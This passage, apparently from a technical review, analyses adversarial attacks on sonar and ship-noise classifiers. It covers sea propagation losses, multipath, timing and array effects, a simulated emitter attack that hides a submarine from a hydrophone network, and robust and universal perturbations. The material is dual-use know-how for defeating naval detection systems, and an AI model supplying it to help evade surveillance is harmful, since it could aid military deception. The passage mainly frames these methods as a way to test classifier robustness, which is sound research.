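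A sonar version could start with the method of Blanford and Williams, who recorded targets and backgrounds separately with a common calibration so that they could add the echoes before forming the image. A tester could add a reflector's echo in the same way and search for the positions that cause the most errors. Blanford and Williams's composites lacked shadows on the rough surface, so the tester would have to add the shadow for each position, because it moves with the object.

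The control would be the same reflectors in random positions, viewed from the same directions. For a detector, the tester must also decide in advance how far a box may be from the correct position and still count as a detection. Steiniger and colleagues' smallest network found 25.5% of the targets with a limit of 1 m and 83.6% with a limit of 2 m. A reflector that moves a correctly placed box 1.5 m to one side would count as a successful attack under the 1 m limit but not under the 2 m limit.

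## Working out what the sea does to an attacking signal

The ship-noise attacks described so far changed data inside a computer. An attacker who has only physical access must put a sound into the water, and the sea alters that sound on its way to the hydrophone. It arrives weaker, mixed with its own reflections, at a slightly different pitch, and after a delay the attacker knows only roughly. Short calculations give the size of each effect and are sometimes enough to show that a claimed attack could not work at the stated distance.

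### Level at the hydrophone

A sound's received level (RL) is its source level minus its transmission loss. For a perturbation P and a target T, the difference between the two received levels is therefore

RL(P) − RL(T) = [SL(P) − SL(T)] − [TL(P) − TL(T)].

The attacker can raise this ratio by transmitting more loudly or by moving closer to the hydrophone.

In open water, sound spreads over an ever larger sphere, and the loss at a distance of r metres is

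TL = 20 · log10(r).

A signal from an emitter 5 km away loses 20 · log10(5), or 14 dB, more than one from 1 km away, so the farther emitter needs a source level 14 dB higher to have the same effect.

The surface and the seabed eventually stop the sound from spreading up and down. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Propagation Modeling* describes a gradual change from spherical to cylindrical spreading, where the loss grows only as 10 · log10(r). Under cylindrical spreading, the loss increases by 7 dB from 1 km to 5 km. *To Relay or not to Relay* (2018) also lists a "practical" compromise halfway between spherical and cylindrical spreading, which gives an increase of 10.5 dB. The cylindrical model assumes a flat seabed and boundaries that reflect all the sound, so it tends to underestimate the loss over soft mud.

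Seawater also turns some of the sound into heat. Francois and Garrison (1982), in *Sound absorption based on ocean measurements*, treat this absorption as the sum of contributions from pure water, magnesium sulfate and boric acid. Engineers often use an older and simpler formula by Thorp, which *Semantic Communication based on Large Language Model for Underwater Image Transmission* (2024) gives as

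α = 0.11f² / (1 + f²) + 44f² / (4100 + f²) + 0.000275f² + 0.003,

with f in kilohertz and α in decibels per kilometre. *Adaptive AUV Hunting Policy with Covert Communication via Diffusion Model* (2025) uses slightly different coefficients, but they change the result at 100 kHz by less than 1%. The last column below combines absorption with spherical spreading.

| Frequency | Absorption per km | Extra source level needed at 5 km instead of 1 km |
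|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 0.004 dB | 14.0 dB |
| 1 kHz | 0.07 dB | 14.3 dB |
| 10 kHz | 1.2 dB | 18.7 dB |
| 100 kHz | 34 dB | 150 dB |

Absorption matters little for a ship-noise classifier that uses only frequencies up to 8 kHz. Over the extra 4 km, it removes about 3 dB at 8 kHz and almost nothing at the lowest frequencies. For an imaging sonar at 100 kHz, it rules out an attack from 5 km, though a signal from an emitter 100 m away would lose only about 3 dB to absorption.

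### Multipath

The simplest case of multipath has two routes, one direct and one reflected from the surface. The surface reflects nearly all the sound that reaches it from below, but it reverses the sign, so a compression comes back as a rarefaction. Domingos, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering*, write the combined pressure as

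p = exp(ikR₁) / R₁ − exp(ikR₂) / R₂,

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For a source at depth zₛ, a hydrophone at depth zᵣ and a horizontal range r, the two path lengths are

R₁ = √(r² + (zₛ − zᵣ)²) and R₂ = √(r² + (zₛ + zᵣ)²).

With a source at a depth of 5 m, a hydrophone at 100 m and a horizontal range of 1 km, the direct path is 1,004.5 m long and the path reflected off the surface is 1,005.5 m. The reflection inverts the sound wave, so the two sounds cancel when the path difference of about 1 m is a whole number of wavelengths, which happens near multiples of 1,500 Hz. They reinforce each other halfway between those frequencies. At 2 km, the difference shrinks to about 0.5 m, and the two sounds cancel near multiples of 3,000 Hz.

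If Δ is the path difference and c the speed of sound, the two paths together differ from the direct path alone by

20 · log10 |2 · sin(πfΔ / c)| decibels.

| Frequency | At 1 km | At 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | −8 dB | −14 dB |
| 750 Hz | +6 dB | +3 dB |
| 1,500 Hz | cancelled | +6 dB |
| 2,250 Hz | +6 dB | +3 dB |
| 3,000 Hz | cancelled | cancelled |

Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation with equal energy at 750, 1,500 and 2,250 Hz and plays it from 1 km away. The 1,500 Hz component doesn't arrive. An attacker who knows this can transmit that component 20 dB louder so that some of it gets through. But if the hydrophone is actually 2 km away, the component arrives 26 dB above the level that the direct path alone would give it without the boost. The component meant to be faint is then the loudest, and an operator may well notice it.

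The table also shows that a shallow source is weak at low frequencies, because the two paths nearly cancel at every range. The spherical formula therefore underestimates the loss for a distant attacker. If the ship's machinery and the emitter are both at a depth of 5 m, moving the emitter from 1 km to 5 km weakens its signal by about 28 dB at 100 Hz, rather than 14 dB, in water deep enough to ignore the seabed. A deeper emitter avoids some of this loss but produces more notches, which are only about 150 Hz apart at a depth of 50 m and a range of 1 km.

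The sign of the reflection is easy to get wrong in a simulation. *Improved multipath time delay estimation using cepstrum subtraction* (2018) puts cancellation at odd numbers of half-wavelengths, which is correct for a reflection that keeps its sign. A sea-surface reflection reverses sign, so the two paths reinforce each other at those frequencies.

Waves make the pattern less extreme. If a rough surface reflects 70% of the amplitude, the notches are about 10 dB deep instead of cancelling the signal almost completely. The seabed adds more paths, and *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* gives delays of more than 100 milliseconds between arrivals in shallow water. In a spectrogram with a new frame every 10 milliseconds, such delays smear a short sound over ten or more columns.

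A classifier may also learn from these patterns. Domingos and colleagues filtered out part of the interference in real ship recordings. The filtered spectrograms alone did not improve classification, but giving the network both the filtered and unfiltered versions raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) by 2.28 percentage points on DeepShip and 2.62 on a later version of VTUAD. Domingos and colleagues suggest that the interference holds useful information about the source's depth, and therefore about the ship's size. If so, an emitter at a different depth from the ship's machinery would add a pattern that does not match the ship's own.

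### Timing

At 300 Hz the wavelength is about 5 m. If the attacker's estimate of the path length is wrong by 2.5 m, the perturbation arrives half a cycle early or late. Its sign relative to the target's sound reverses, so a tone meant to cancel a machinery line makes it stronger.

For a cancelling tone as strong as the original, a path error of d leaves a fraction

2 · |sin(πd / λ)|

of the original amplitude, where λ is the wavelength. At 300 Hz, an error of 25 cm leaves 31%, a reduction of 10 dB. At 83 cm, a sixth of a wavelength, the attacker achieves nothing, and at 2.5 m the line is 6 dB louder than before. The break-even error is 5 m at 50 Hz but only 8 cm at 3 kHz.

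An attacker would have trouble meeting even the looser of these tolerances. The relevant distance starts at the ship's vibrating machinery, which may be far from the ship's reported position, since a large tanker is more than 200 m long. The attacker also needs the hydrophone's position, which the navy that laid it is unlikely to publish.

Timing matters much less when the attacker only wants to add energy to an empty band, since the added sound has no other sound to match. Even in an occupied band, the powers of unrelated sounds add on average, so the attacker can still raise the level by transmitting louder. In the earlier example of a spectrogram cell raised by 0.6 dB, an attacker who can't control the phase must transmit about 15 dB louder, which leaves the added sound only 8 dB below the ship's.

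Slower features allow larger errors. If a propeller's blades pass ten times a second, the noise swells every 100 milliseconds. To place extra pulses midway between the ship's own, the attacker needs a delay of 50 milliseconds, or 75 m of path, so an error of a few metres would make little difference.

### Motion and changing water

An emitter approaching the hydrophone at 5 m/s, about 10 knots, raises every frequency by v/c, or one part in 300, so a 300 Hz tone shifts by 1 Hz. A 25-millisecond frame is too short to resolve this change, so the shift hardly affects an attack that only adds energy to Mel bands. But the shift badly disrupts an attack that uses a tone to cancel one from the target. If the target's tone has no matching shift, the two tones drift through a full cycle of relative phase every second, alternately cancelling and reinforcing each other.

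Measurements at sea show how quickly the rest of the channel changes. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (Li, Chitre and colleagues, 2026) collects recordings of test signals from eight experiments and extracts each channel's response over time. In one experiment, off Rhode Island, a ship towed the transmitter at up to 1.5 m/s, 3 to 7 km from the receiver. At 1.4 m/s, the arrivals drift by 56 milliseconds in a minute. After Li and colleagues removed this steady drift, the strongest arrivals spanned about 7 milliseconds, and their pattern still fluctuated at up to nearly 1 Hz.

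Sound takes between 2 and 4.7 seconds to cover those distances, so the channel might change before an attacker's correction arrives, even if the attacker can read the hydrophone's output. These measurements were made around 13 kHz, however. At 300 Hz the same movement of the water shifts the phase about 40 times less, so low machinery tones are easier to track than the experiment suggests.

Uncertainty in the speed of sound adds another error. The speed depends on temperature, salinity and pressure, so it varies with depth and from day to day. Over 5 km, an error of 0.75 m/s in the average speed is equivalent to 2.5 m of path, enough to invert a 300 Hz tone. A change of roughly a quarter of a degree in the water's temperature would cause an error that large. If the ship's sound crosses the same water, part of the error affects the ship's sound and the attacking signal equally and cancels.

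Sound also bends toward layers of water where it travels more slowly, which can leave a shadow zone that very little sound enters. A perturbation that should be loud enough according to the formulas may then barely reach the hydrophone, while a target at another depth remains audible.

### Noise and transducers

When the attacker adds energy to an empty band, the signal has to be detectable against the sea's noise rather than the ship's. With moderate shipping and a wind of 5 m/s, the noise formulas in *Adaptive AUV Hunting Policy with Covert Communication via Diffusion Model* give about 68 dB per hertz at 100 Hz, 61 dB at 1 kHz and 46 dB at 10 kHz. Each frequency cell in a 25-millisecond frame covers about 40 Hz, which adds 16 dB, so a cell at 1 kHz holds about 77 dB of noise. To raise that by 0.6 dB, the attacking signal must arrive at 69 dB. From 1 km away under spherical spreading, this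 requires a source level of 129 dB, however quiet the ship is.

The source level in turn sets the power. A source that radiates P watts of sound equally in all directions has a level of about

SL = 171 + 10 · log10(P).

The next table assumes that the ship is 1 km from the hydrophone, that sound spreads spherically, and that the added sound has the same spectrum as the ship's but arrives 8 dB below it. The ships are the fishing vessel (140 dB) and the tanker (195 dB) from the first section.

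| Distance of emitter | Against the fishing vessel | Against the tanker |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 118 dB, 5 microwatts | 173 dB, 1.6 watts |
| 1 km | 132 dB, 0.13 milliwatts | 187 dB, 40 watts |
| 5 km | 146 dB, 3 milliwatts | 201 dB, 1,000 watts |

*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* says that acoustic modems consume 10 to 100 watts while transmitting, and not all of that becomes sound. A device that draws this much power has more than enough against the fishing vessel at any of these distances, but it would have to be close to the hydrophone to work against the tanker.

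Bandwidth is often the tighter limit. A small transducer radiates low frequencies poorly. To keep the same level at 100 Hz as at 10 kHz, it must displace 10,000 times as much water on each stroke. Six of the eight transmissions in the channel library used centre frequencies between 12.5 and 25 kHz or a band around 6 kHz, and the deepest, from the Mariana Trench, used 18 kHz. The exception was an ocean-crossing experiment at 75 Hz with a bandwidth of about 40 Hz. None covered the range from about 100 Hz to 3 kHz, where many of a ship's tones lie.

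An emitter limited to 4–8 kHz can reach half the frequency range of a classifier that stops at 8 kHz, but only the top quarter of its Mel scale. A tester should therefore restrict the perturbation to the band of a real transducer while computing it, because filtering a finished perturbation would remove any part of the attack outside that band.

### Hydrophone arrays

A single hydrophone adds up sound from all directions, but an array can separate sounds by bearing because a wave from one side reaches its hydrophones one after another. The processor delays each recording so that sound from a chosen bearing lines up, then adds the recordings. Sound from other bearings stays out of step and partly cancels.

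For N hydrophones in a line, spaced s apart and listening at right angles to the line, a sound from θ to one side keeps a fraction

|sin(Nπs · sin θ / λ) / (N · sin(πs · sin θ / λ))|

of its amplitude. Take 32 hydrophones spaced 2.5 m apart, with the ship straight ahead and the emitter 10° to one side. At 300 Hz the emitter loses about 23 dB, so the 146 dB it needed at 5 km becomes 169 dB. At 50 Hz it loses only 3 dB, because the array is short compared with the wavelength. An emitter 1° from the ship loses about 1 dB even at 300 Hz.

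The emitter may also appear as a second contact in a beam of its own, which is one reason an array can serve as a defence. But beams separate sounds less cleanly at sea than in the formula. *A Multi-task Learning Balanced Attention Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that multipath spreads a target's sound in space as well as time and degrades beam-based recognition. A vertical array, the most common kind in the channel library, separates sounds by vertical angle but cannot distinguish bearings.

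An emitter on the target avoids several of these difficulties. It has nearly the same range, bearing and speed as the machinery, so the transmission losses almost match and the array can't separate the two. Phase remains a problem because the path difference between the two sources depends on the hydrophone's direction. If the emitter is 10 m forward of the machinery, the difference is close to zero for a hydrophone off the ship's side, but 10 m, or two wavelengths at 300 Hz, for one dead ahead.

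### The designer's uncertainty

The sea alters the ship's sound too, and the classifier's designer often knows the channel no better than the attacker does. A tug's sound can arrive with notches at many different frequencies, and the classifier has to label every version as a tug. At longer distances, it also has only the lowest frequencies to use, as Elsborg and colleagues found. An attacker might therefore need to alter only a few low bands when the ship is far away. Arrays are worst at separating sounds by direction in those bands, but small transducers are also worst at transmitting in them.

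Designers can train on simulated channels, but errors in the simulation may mislead the network. Xu, Xie and Wang (2023) warn of this bias in *Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition based on Smoothness-inducing Regularization and Spectrogram-based Data Augmentation*, and use simulated signals only in an added penalty during training, rather than as ordinary labelled examples.

Uncertainty differs slightly between the two sides. The owner of a fixed hydrophone can record passing ships for months and learn how the site changes their sound. The attacker normally has no access to those recordings, but can choose when and where to transmit.

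The attacker's goal also matters. Suppose a perturbation works in 30% of channel conditions and the classifier labels 20 clips. If conditions vary independently from clip to clip, the attacker is almost certain to cause at least one error but has only about a 2% chance of getting most of the clips mislabeled. Real conditions persist from one clip to the next, so successes will come in runs and the 2% figure will be too low. Still, causing a false alarm is much easier than keeping a ship misidentified for an hour.

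### Simulating the channel

In *UA-Bench*, Sun, An and colleagues (2026) provide a useful starting point for a test. They generated ship noise and sonar signals from formulas, then passed each sound through BELLHOP, a program that traces the routes sound can take through water. They drew sound-speed profiles from 100 annual averages in the northern South China Sea and varied the range and both depths by up to 10%. At 1 km, a 10% change in range is 100 m, or 20 wavelengths at 300 Hz, so it randomises the phase completely. But it moves the first notch in the earlier example, at 1,500 Hz, by only about 150 Hz in either direction.

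Sun and colleagues scaled every received clip to the same peak, which removes its absolute level. An attack test would need to combine the ship's sound, the perturbation and the noise before any such scaling, or the difference in transmission loss would disappear. They also assumed a silt seabed throughout and used annual averages, so a wider test should include other seabed types and daily and seasonal changes.

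They kept all versions of a source on the same side of the data split. Someone testing an attack should likewise compute the perturbation on one set of channels and count errors on another. The random-noise control has to start from the emitter's position and pass through the same channels as the attack.

Researchers can check the simulation against measured channels. Li and colleagues' software plays any signal through a recorded channel and adds noise modelled on the site, including impulsive noise where it occurs. Each channel is valid only in the band of its original test signal, so most can't be used to test an attack on low-frequency ship noise. Li and colleagues validated the replays by how well a communications receiver performed on them, which doesn't establish that a ship classifier would respond to them as it does to signals at sea.

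| Effect | What it demands of the attacker | How a test should simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading and absorption | More source level, or a position closer to the hydrophone | Apply separate losses to target and perturbation, and try both spherical and cylindrical spreading |
| Multipath | A sound that works with notches at many different frequencies | Give each source its own paths, reverse the sign at the surface, and vary range and depth |
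| Timing error | Path estimates good to a fraction of a wavelength, if tones must add or cancel | Shift the perturbation by random delays covering at least one full cycle of its lowest tone |
| Doppler shift | Knowledge of both speeds, if tones must match | Stretch or compress each waveform according to its source's speed |
| Changing sound speed | Up-to-date knowledge of the water along the path | Draw profiles from different days and seasons, and hold some out for the test |
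| Ambient noise | Enough level to change cells that already contain noise | Add recorded noise from the site at several levels, after propagation |
| Transducer limits | A perturbation within the device's band and power | Impose both limits while computing the perturbation |
| Hydrophone array | A bearing close to the target's, or much more power | Simulate every hydrophone, form the beams, and vary the angle between emitter and target |

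## Computing an attack that must travel through water

An attacker who knows how the sea will alter a sound can allow for it by including the physics of propagation when computing the perturbation. One published study has done this for an underwater classifier. In *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, Robert Bassett, Austin Van Dellen and Anthony Austin of the US Naval Postgraduate School computed signals that fooled three networks in almost every case. They worked entirely in simulation, and their model of the sea omits most of the effects that make a real attack difficult.

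### A submarine, an emitter and one hydrophone

In the study's scenario, a submarine wants to pass a hydrophone unnoticed. The submarine makes a sound g(t), and a separate emitter plays a second sound f(t). The pressure u in the water follows the wave equation:

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t) · δ(x − xₑ) + g(t) · δ(x − xₛ).

The term ∇²u measures how much the pressure at a point differs from the pressure around it, and c is the speed of sound, here 1,525 m/s. The last two terms add the two sounds at the positions of the emitter and the submarine. The hydrophone records the pressure at its position, software turns the recording into a spectrogram in decibels, and a network labels the spectrogram "malicious" (submarine present) or "benign".

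The attacker looks for the f that maximizes the network's loss, but f must travel through the water before it can affect the spectrogram.

A second constraint keeps f within the frequency range of a real loudspeaker, which the team set at 100 to 6,000 Hz. After computing each step, the method removes any part of it outside that range. Only the lower limit had any effect, because a simulation with 6,000 time steps per second cannot represent frequencies above 3,000 Hz.

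### One wave solution instead of thousands

To solve the wave equation by computer, Bassett and colleagues divided a square of water, 100 m on each side, into 23,270 triangles. The pressure at the triangles' 11,836 corners over 6,000 time steps forms a list u of about 71 million numbers. The wave equation becomes one large linear system,

A u = B f + C g,

where B and C feed the two sounds into the water and A links the pressures at successive time steps. Another matrix, Dᵀ, picks out the pressure at the hydrophone, so the recording is

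s = Dᵀ A⁻¹ (B f + C g).

The obvious way to compute s is from right to left. The program takes a trial signal f, simulates the whole square for one second, and keeps only the 6,000 values at the hydrophone. An optimiser may revise f dozens of times, and every revision needs a new simulation. Each gradient requires one more simulation, called the adjoint, which carries the loss's sensitivity backward from the hydrophone to the emitter.

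The same product can also start from the left. If Y solves the adjoint equation Aᵀ Y = D, then

s = Yᵀ (B f + C g).

Since Y does not depend on f, the program can compute it once and reuse it for every trial signal. This requires only one solution, rather than one for each of the roughly 6,000 moments at which the hydrophone records. Neither the water nor the hydrophone changes during the second, so the effect of a click depends only on how long ago it happened, and the solution for one moment is a shifted copy of the solution for any other.

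In physical terms, Y holds the hydrophone's response to a click from any point in the square. If a click of strength 1 at the emitter produces 0.5 at the hydrophone one step later and 0.2 the step after that, then a click of 1 followed by a click of −1 produces 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Finding the result for any other signal takes the same simple arithmetic. The gradient is equally cheap:

dLoss/df = (dLoss/ds) · YᵀB.

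The team measured the average time for each calculation on one 16-core computer:

| Calculation | Inception V3 | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, with a new simulation | 6.8 s | 6.7 s | 6.7 s |
| Loss, with the stored solution | 0.070 s | 0.049 s | 0.10 s |
| Speed-up | 97 times | 137 times | 67 times |
| Gradient, with two new simulations | 13 s | 13 s | 13 s |
| Gradient, with the stored solution | 0.15 s | 0.11 s | 0.14 s |
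| Speed-up | 87 times | 118 times | 93 times |

The team computed about 2,300 signals. At 30 gradients per signal, the slow method would have taken more than ten days. The fast one would have taken about two and a half hours, which is consistent with the "few hours" the team reports.

With a fixed emitter and submarine, two ordinary simulations of a click, one from each position, would have saved as much computation. The adjoint solution is more useful when the sources move, because it covers every position in the square as long as the hydrophone stays still.

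### Results on pure tones

The simulated submarine and the harmless sources all emit pure sine waves, at 80 frequencies spaced 10 Hz apart from 10 to 800 Hz. Tones up to 400 Hz count as malicious and higher ones as benign. For each frequency, the team simulated the received tone and added random noise, 40 times for training and 10 times for validation, giving 3,200 and 800 spectrograms respectively. The team used another 800 to decide when to stop training. The three networks were already trained to recognize photographs, and the team retrained only their final layers.

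For every validation spectrogram that a network had labelled correctly, the optimiser started from silence and took up to 100 steps. It checked the network's label every ten steps and stopped once that label was wrong.

The attack reduced Inception V3's accuracy from 97.75% to zero, GoogLeNet's from 97.50% to zero, and VGG-19's from 95.88% to 0.125%, or one spectrogram out of 800. Half the validation tones were benign, so in many of the successful attacks the classifier raised a false alarm rather than missing a submarine.

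The study shows two signals in detail. With a submarine tone at 260 Hz, Inception V3 classified the source as malicious with 99.0% confidence. An emitter signal with about a tenth of the tone's amplitude (about 20 dB lower) reduced this to 0.01%. With a 70 Hz tone, a signal with just over a twentieth of the tone's amplitude (nearly 26 dB lower) reduced GoogLeNet's confidence from 95.7% to 0.01%.

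Both signals must have worked mainly through their effect on the quieter cells, where a weak sound can change the level by many decibels. Neither can have worked by cancelling the tone, because in the first example a signal with a tenth of the tone's amplitude could lower the tone by only about 1 dB, and in the second the emitter is not allowed to transmit at 70 Hz. Bassett and colleagues point to one barely visible difference in the 70 Hz example, near 1,150 Hz.

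The figures of 10 and 20 times come from these two examples. The study reports that many of the other signals were also much weaker than the submarine's, but gives no distribution. It set no perturbation budget and relied on early stopping to keep the signals small, so its success rate near 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the signals were. It also had no control in which the emitter played random noise of equal energy.

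### An emitter in line with the target

In the study, the submarine is at (5, 75), the emitter at (9.75, 68.75) and the hydrophone at (52.5, 12.5), with coordinates in metres. The displacement from the submarine to the emitter is (4.75, −6.25), exactly a tenth of the displacement from the submarine to the hydrophone, (47.5, −62.5). The emitter therefore lies on the straight line between the other two, 7.85 m from the submarine and 70.65 m from the hydrophone.

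An array at the hydrophone's position would receive both sounds from the same bearing and could not separate them. This did not affect the study's results, which came from a single hydrophone, but the layout cannot show how an array would change them.

The emitter is also very close to the submarine's machinery. If the submarine turned around, the emitter's sound would go from arriving 5 milliseconds before the submarine's to 5 milliseconds after it, a shift of 2.7 cycles at 260 Hz. An emitter mounted on the hull could be this close, but one on a separate vehicle would need to hold its position very precisely.

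### A very simple sea

The simulated water has no surface or seabed, and its edges reflect little sound. In three dimensions, water like this only delays and weakens sound. An attacker who knows the distance can undo both effects by transmitting earlier and louder. The wave equation then constrains the attack only mildly, and the attack is close to editing the hydrophone's waveform digitally, except below 100 Hz.

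The simulation has two dimensions, so each source behaves like an endless line and its sound falls off more slowly than in open water. This barely affects the comparison between emitter and submarine, because they are at similar distances from the hydrophone. The short range matters more, because at 78.5 m the hydrophone is about one submarine's length from the target, and a real submarine at that distance would act as a row of separate sources.

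The triangles are too large for these frequencies. Their average area is 0.43 m², so their sides are about 1 m long. At 800 Hz the wavelength is 1.9 m, which gives about two elements per wavelength. That is close to the minimum a grid needs to represent a wave at all, and engineers using simple elements of this kind usually want about ten. There are only 1.3 elements per wavelength at 1,150 Hz, and at 3,000 Hz, still within the emitter's allowed band, one element spans two wavelengths.

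A coarse grid makes sound travel at the wrong speed. In a one-dimensional version of the scheme with the same element size and time step, a 400 Hz wave travels about 10% too fast, which produces an error of 1.7 cycles between the emitter and the hydrophone. The networks learned from the same simulation, so the attack and the networks share this error. In real water, the same signals would produce a different sound at the hydrophone. Replaying the finished signals on a grid with much smaller triangles would show how many still work.

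### Signals fitted to one second of noise

The optimiser worked on noisy spectrograms and had access to the exact noise in each, the phase of the submarine's tone and the network's weights. An attacker at sea could not know the noise before it arrived.

Bassett and colleagues made the strength of the noise in each frequency band proportional to the strength of the received tone in that band. A 750 Hz tone therefore has noise concentrated around 750 Hz, and the background helps to identify the source. Sea noise does not depend on which submarine is passing. The emitter's signals also seem to have worked by changing quiet cells. Sea noise would fill many of those cells, so a signal would have to be louder to change them.

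All the training and validation sets use the same 80 tones from the same position, and differ only in noise. The networks never had to classify a new frequency, or the mixture of tones, pulses and broadband noise that a vessel produces. The 10.7-millisecond windows also blur together frequencies less than about 94 Hz apart, so the tones at 400 and 410 Hz look similar despite having different labels. A very small perturbation may be enough to cause a tone this close to the boundary to be misclassified.

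A tester could settle some of these doubts without running another wave simulation, because the stored adjoint solution already covers other emitter positions. The tester could add fresh noise to each finished recording, start the emitter a few milliseconds late, or move it by a metre, and then count the errors again. The study reports no such tests.

### Optimising over many channels

If the attacker cannot know the channel, the usual remedy is to compute one signal that works on average over many. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. For an emitter and a ship, the objective is

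maximise over f: E[ Loss(Φ(S(hₛ ∗ g + hₑ ∗ f + n)), y) ],

where E is an average over random cases. In each case, hₛ and hₑ are the channels from the ship and the emitter, n is the noise, S is the spectrogram calculation, and the asterisk stands for adding up the delayed and weakened copies of a sound that a channel produces. At each step, the optimiser draws a few cases, averages their gradients and adjusts f. It must also keep f within a budget.

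Attacks on speech recognition apply the same idea using measurements of real rooms. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes perturbations that protect speakers from automatic transcription, and averages over 615 room responses, random noise and different recordings. A room response is a recording of a click in a room, including its echoes. An open textbook on the subject, hosted by eCampusOntario, gives a version of the method for images that measures the size of the change after the transformation. The equivalent for sonar would limit the signal's strength at the hydrophone, where an operator might notice it, rather than at the emitter.

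Most speech studies pass the voice and the perturbation through the same room response. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*. At sea, it holds approximately for an emitter mounted beside the ship's machinery. An emitter elsewhere needs its own channel response, and using the ship's instead would make the attack look easier than it is.

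Ordinary ship recordings cannot supply the two channels separately because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each recording combines the source with its propagation, and neither can be changed alone. Zhang and colleagues add that field recordings rarely come with information about the conditions. If a tester passes a public ship recording through a simulated channel, the ship's sound has gone through two channels and the perturbation through only one. Testers can avoid this by generating the ship's sound from a physical model, as both teams do for other purposes.

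An attack that must work in many channels has to be louder. In the earlier two-path example, a component at 750 Hz arrived 6 dB stronger than by the direct path alone at 1 km and 3 dB stronger at 2 km. Ignoring ordinary spreading, an attack that must work at both ranges therefore needs 3 dB more transmitted power at this frequency than one designed only for 1 km. At 100 Hz it needs 6 dB more. At 1,500 Hz the sound cancels at 1 km, so extra power doesn't help. The optimiser will probably move energy to frequencies that survive in most channels, even if the classifier is less sensitive to them.

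The average can also hide failures, because a signal that causes enormous losses in half the channels and none in the rest can have a higher average than one that works modestly in all of them. A tester should therefore count errors in each channel separately. Nobody has published how much louder the signal must be when this method is used for ship noise.

### One signal for any moment

Averaging over recordings and start times as well as channels produces a universal perturbation. No universal perturbation has been published for ship noise, so the closest evidence comes from speech, radio and household electronics.

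DeSmet, Girard and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, designed a signal that an attacker can play in a loop without knowing when the recording starts. They trained it on random time shifts and limited it to frequencies present in the original data. They first tested it on a ResNet18 that classified spectrograms of one-second recordings of ten spoken commands. With the signal 10 dB below the speech, or about a third of its amplitude, the attack succeeded 30 to 37% of the time at every shift. A version trained without the shifts succeeded 35% of the time when perfectly aligned with the recording and less than 15% otherwise.

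Making the signal insensitive to timing therefore barely reduced the attack's effectiveness in that test. Using one universal signal for every recording reduced it far more, since FGSM, which was fitted to each recording, did better than the looped signal, particularly when the perturbations were faint. The looped signal's success rate dropped to between 15 and 20% against a second network with the same architecture and training data but unknown weights.

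The frequency limit may help at sea, where distance removes high frequencies first. When DeSmet and colleagues filtered out high frequencies and used networks trained on filtered speech, their signal still succeeded at least 32% of the time. The other attacks fell from 40% to below 20% when the filter removed everything above 500 Hz. The looped signal succeeded 70 to 73% of the time at 10 dB on electrical emissions from 20 household devices. These emissions are steady machine signals, so they may resemble ship machinery more closely than speech does. All these tests took place on a computer.

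Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four networks that remove noise from speech. Using up to 20,000 steps for one known sentence, they found perturbations that listeners generally could not hear but that turned the output into gibberish. This also worked in simulated rooms. They could not find an imperceptible perturbation that worked on many sentences, even with the room and background noise held constant, which is a much easier case than the sea.

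Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) target maritime radio in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Their search objective penalises noise whose average energy exceeds a chosen fraction of the speech's. In their worked example, the fraction is one half, which puts the noise only 3 dB below the speech. Even noise trained on a single recording worked on others, which is less surprising if it was that loud.

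These results cannot give a figure for sonar because the tasks differ too much. But raising the perturbation from 20 dB below the target to 10 dB below takes ten times the power. For the 195 dB tanker, an emitter at the same distance from the hydrophone as the ship would need 25 watts of sound power instead of 2.5. The perturbation must also be strong enough to work despite background noise. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that noise added after a subtle perturbation can make it ineffective.

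A submarine's crew knows what their own vessel sounds like, so unlike someone attacking unknown speech, they can compute a perturbation for that vessel alone. The radio study used a similar approach, with a separate universal perturbation for each type of signal. This was more effective than one perturbation for all types, and at low strength it also outperformed PGD.

Besides being loud, a looped signal could appear as a regular comb of lines on a narrowband display that averages over several minutes. A signal that repeats every second has all its energy at whole multiples of 1 Hz, and one that repeats every four seconds has it at whole multiples of 0.25 Hz. An attacker could vary the signal to break up the comb, but would then need many signals that all work.

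### What loudspeaker tests have shown

Speech researchers have had considerable success in making computed attacks work as physical sound. The early attack that failed after playback across a room did not account for the room's effect on the sound. Later in 2018, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* included simulated reverberation and noise in the calculation and reported 100% success through loudspeakers and by radio. No participant in its listening test heard the hidden phrase.

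Similar methods became common. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) surveys attacks that use room responses, band limits and white noise to prepare a signal for playback. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) prepares adversarial music in a similar way, applying a random room response at some optimisation steps, and tests it with real playback and recording devices.

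*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played 100 English sentences through a loudspeaker, recorded them on smartphones and transcribed the recordings. Clean sentences, which served as a control, had a word error rate of 7.45%, compared with 78.23% for altered ones, so the loudspeaker and room alone did not cause the errors. The phones faced the loudspeaker in one indoor setting, and the volume never changed. The study did not play sentences with random noise of equal energy.

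Other tests used even shorter distances or were simulated. For *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), researchers recorded attacks in a soundproof studio with the microphone 0.3 m from the loudspeaker, though they used three loudspeakers, costing from about $50 to $300, and three kinds of recorder. *AS2T* (2022) describes a large physical evaluation as difficult and simulates playback with measured room responses and four kinds of noise.

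These experiments show that a perturbation can survive a loudspeaker, an echoing room and a microphone if its designer has allowed for them, which makes a successful attack through water more plausible. But in the smartphone test, one loudspeaker played the speech and the perturbation together, already aligned, so the attacker controlled all the sound the microphone was supposed to pick up. A sonar attacker has to add the perturbation to the noise a ship already makes, often from a different position and over distances thousands of times greater, while the attacker and the ship may both be moving.

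### Trials in water

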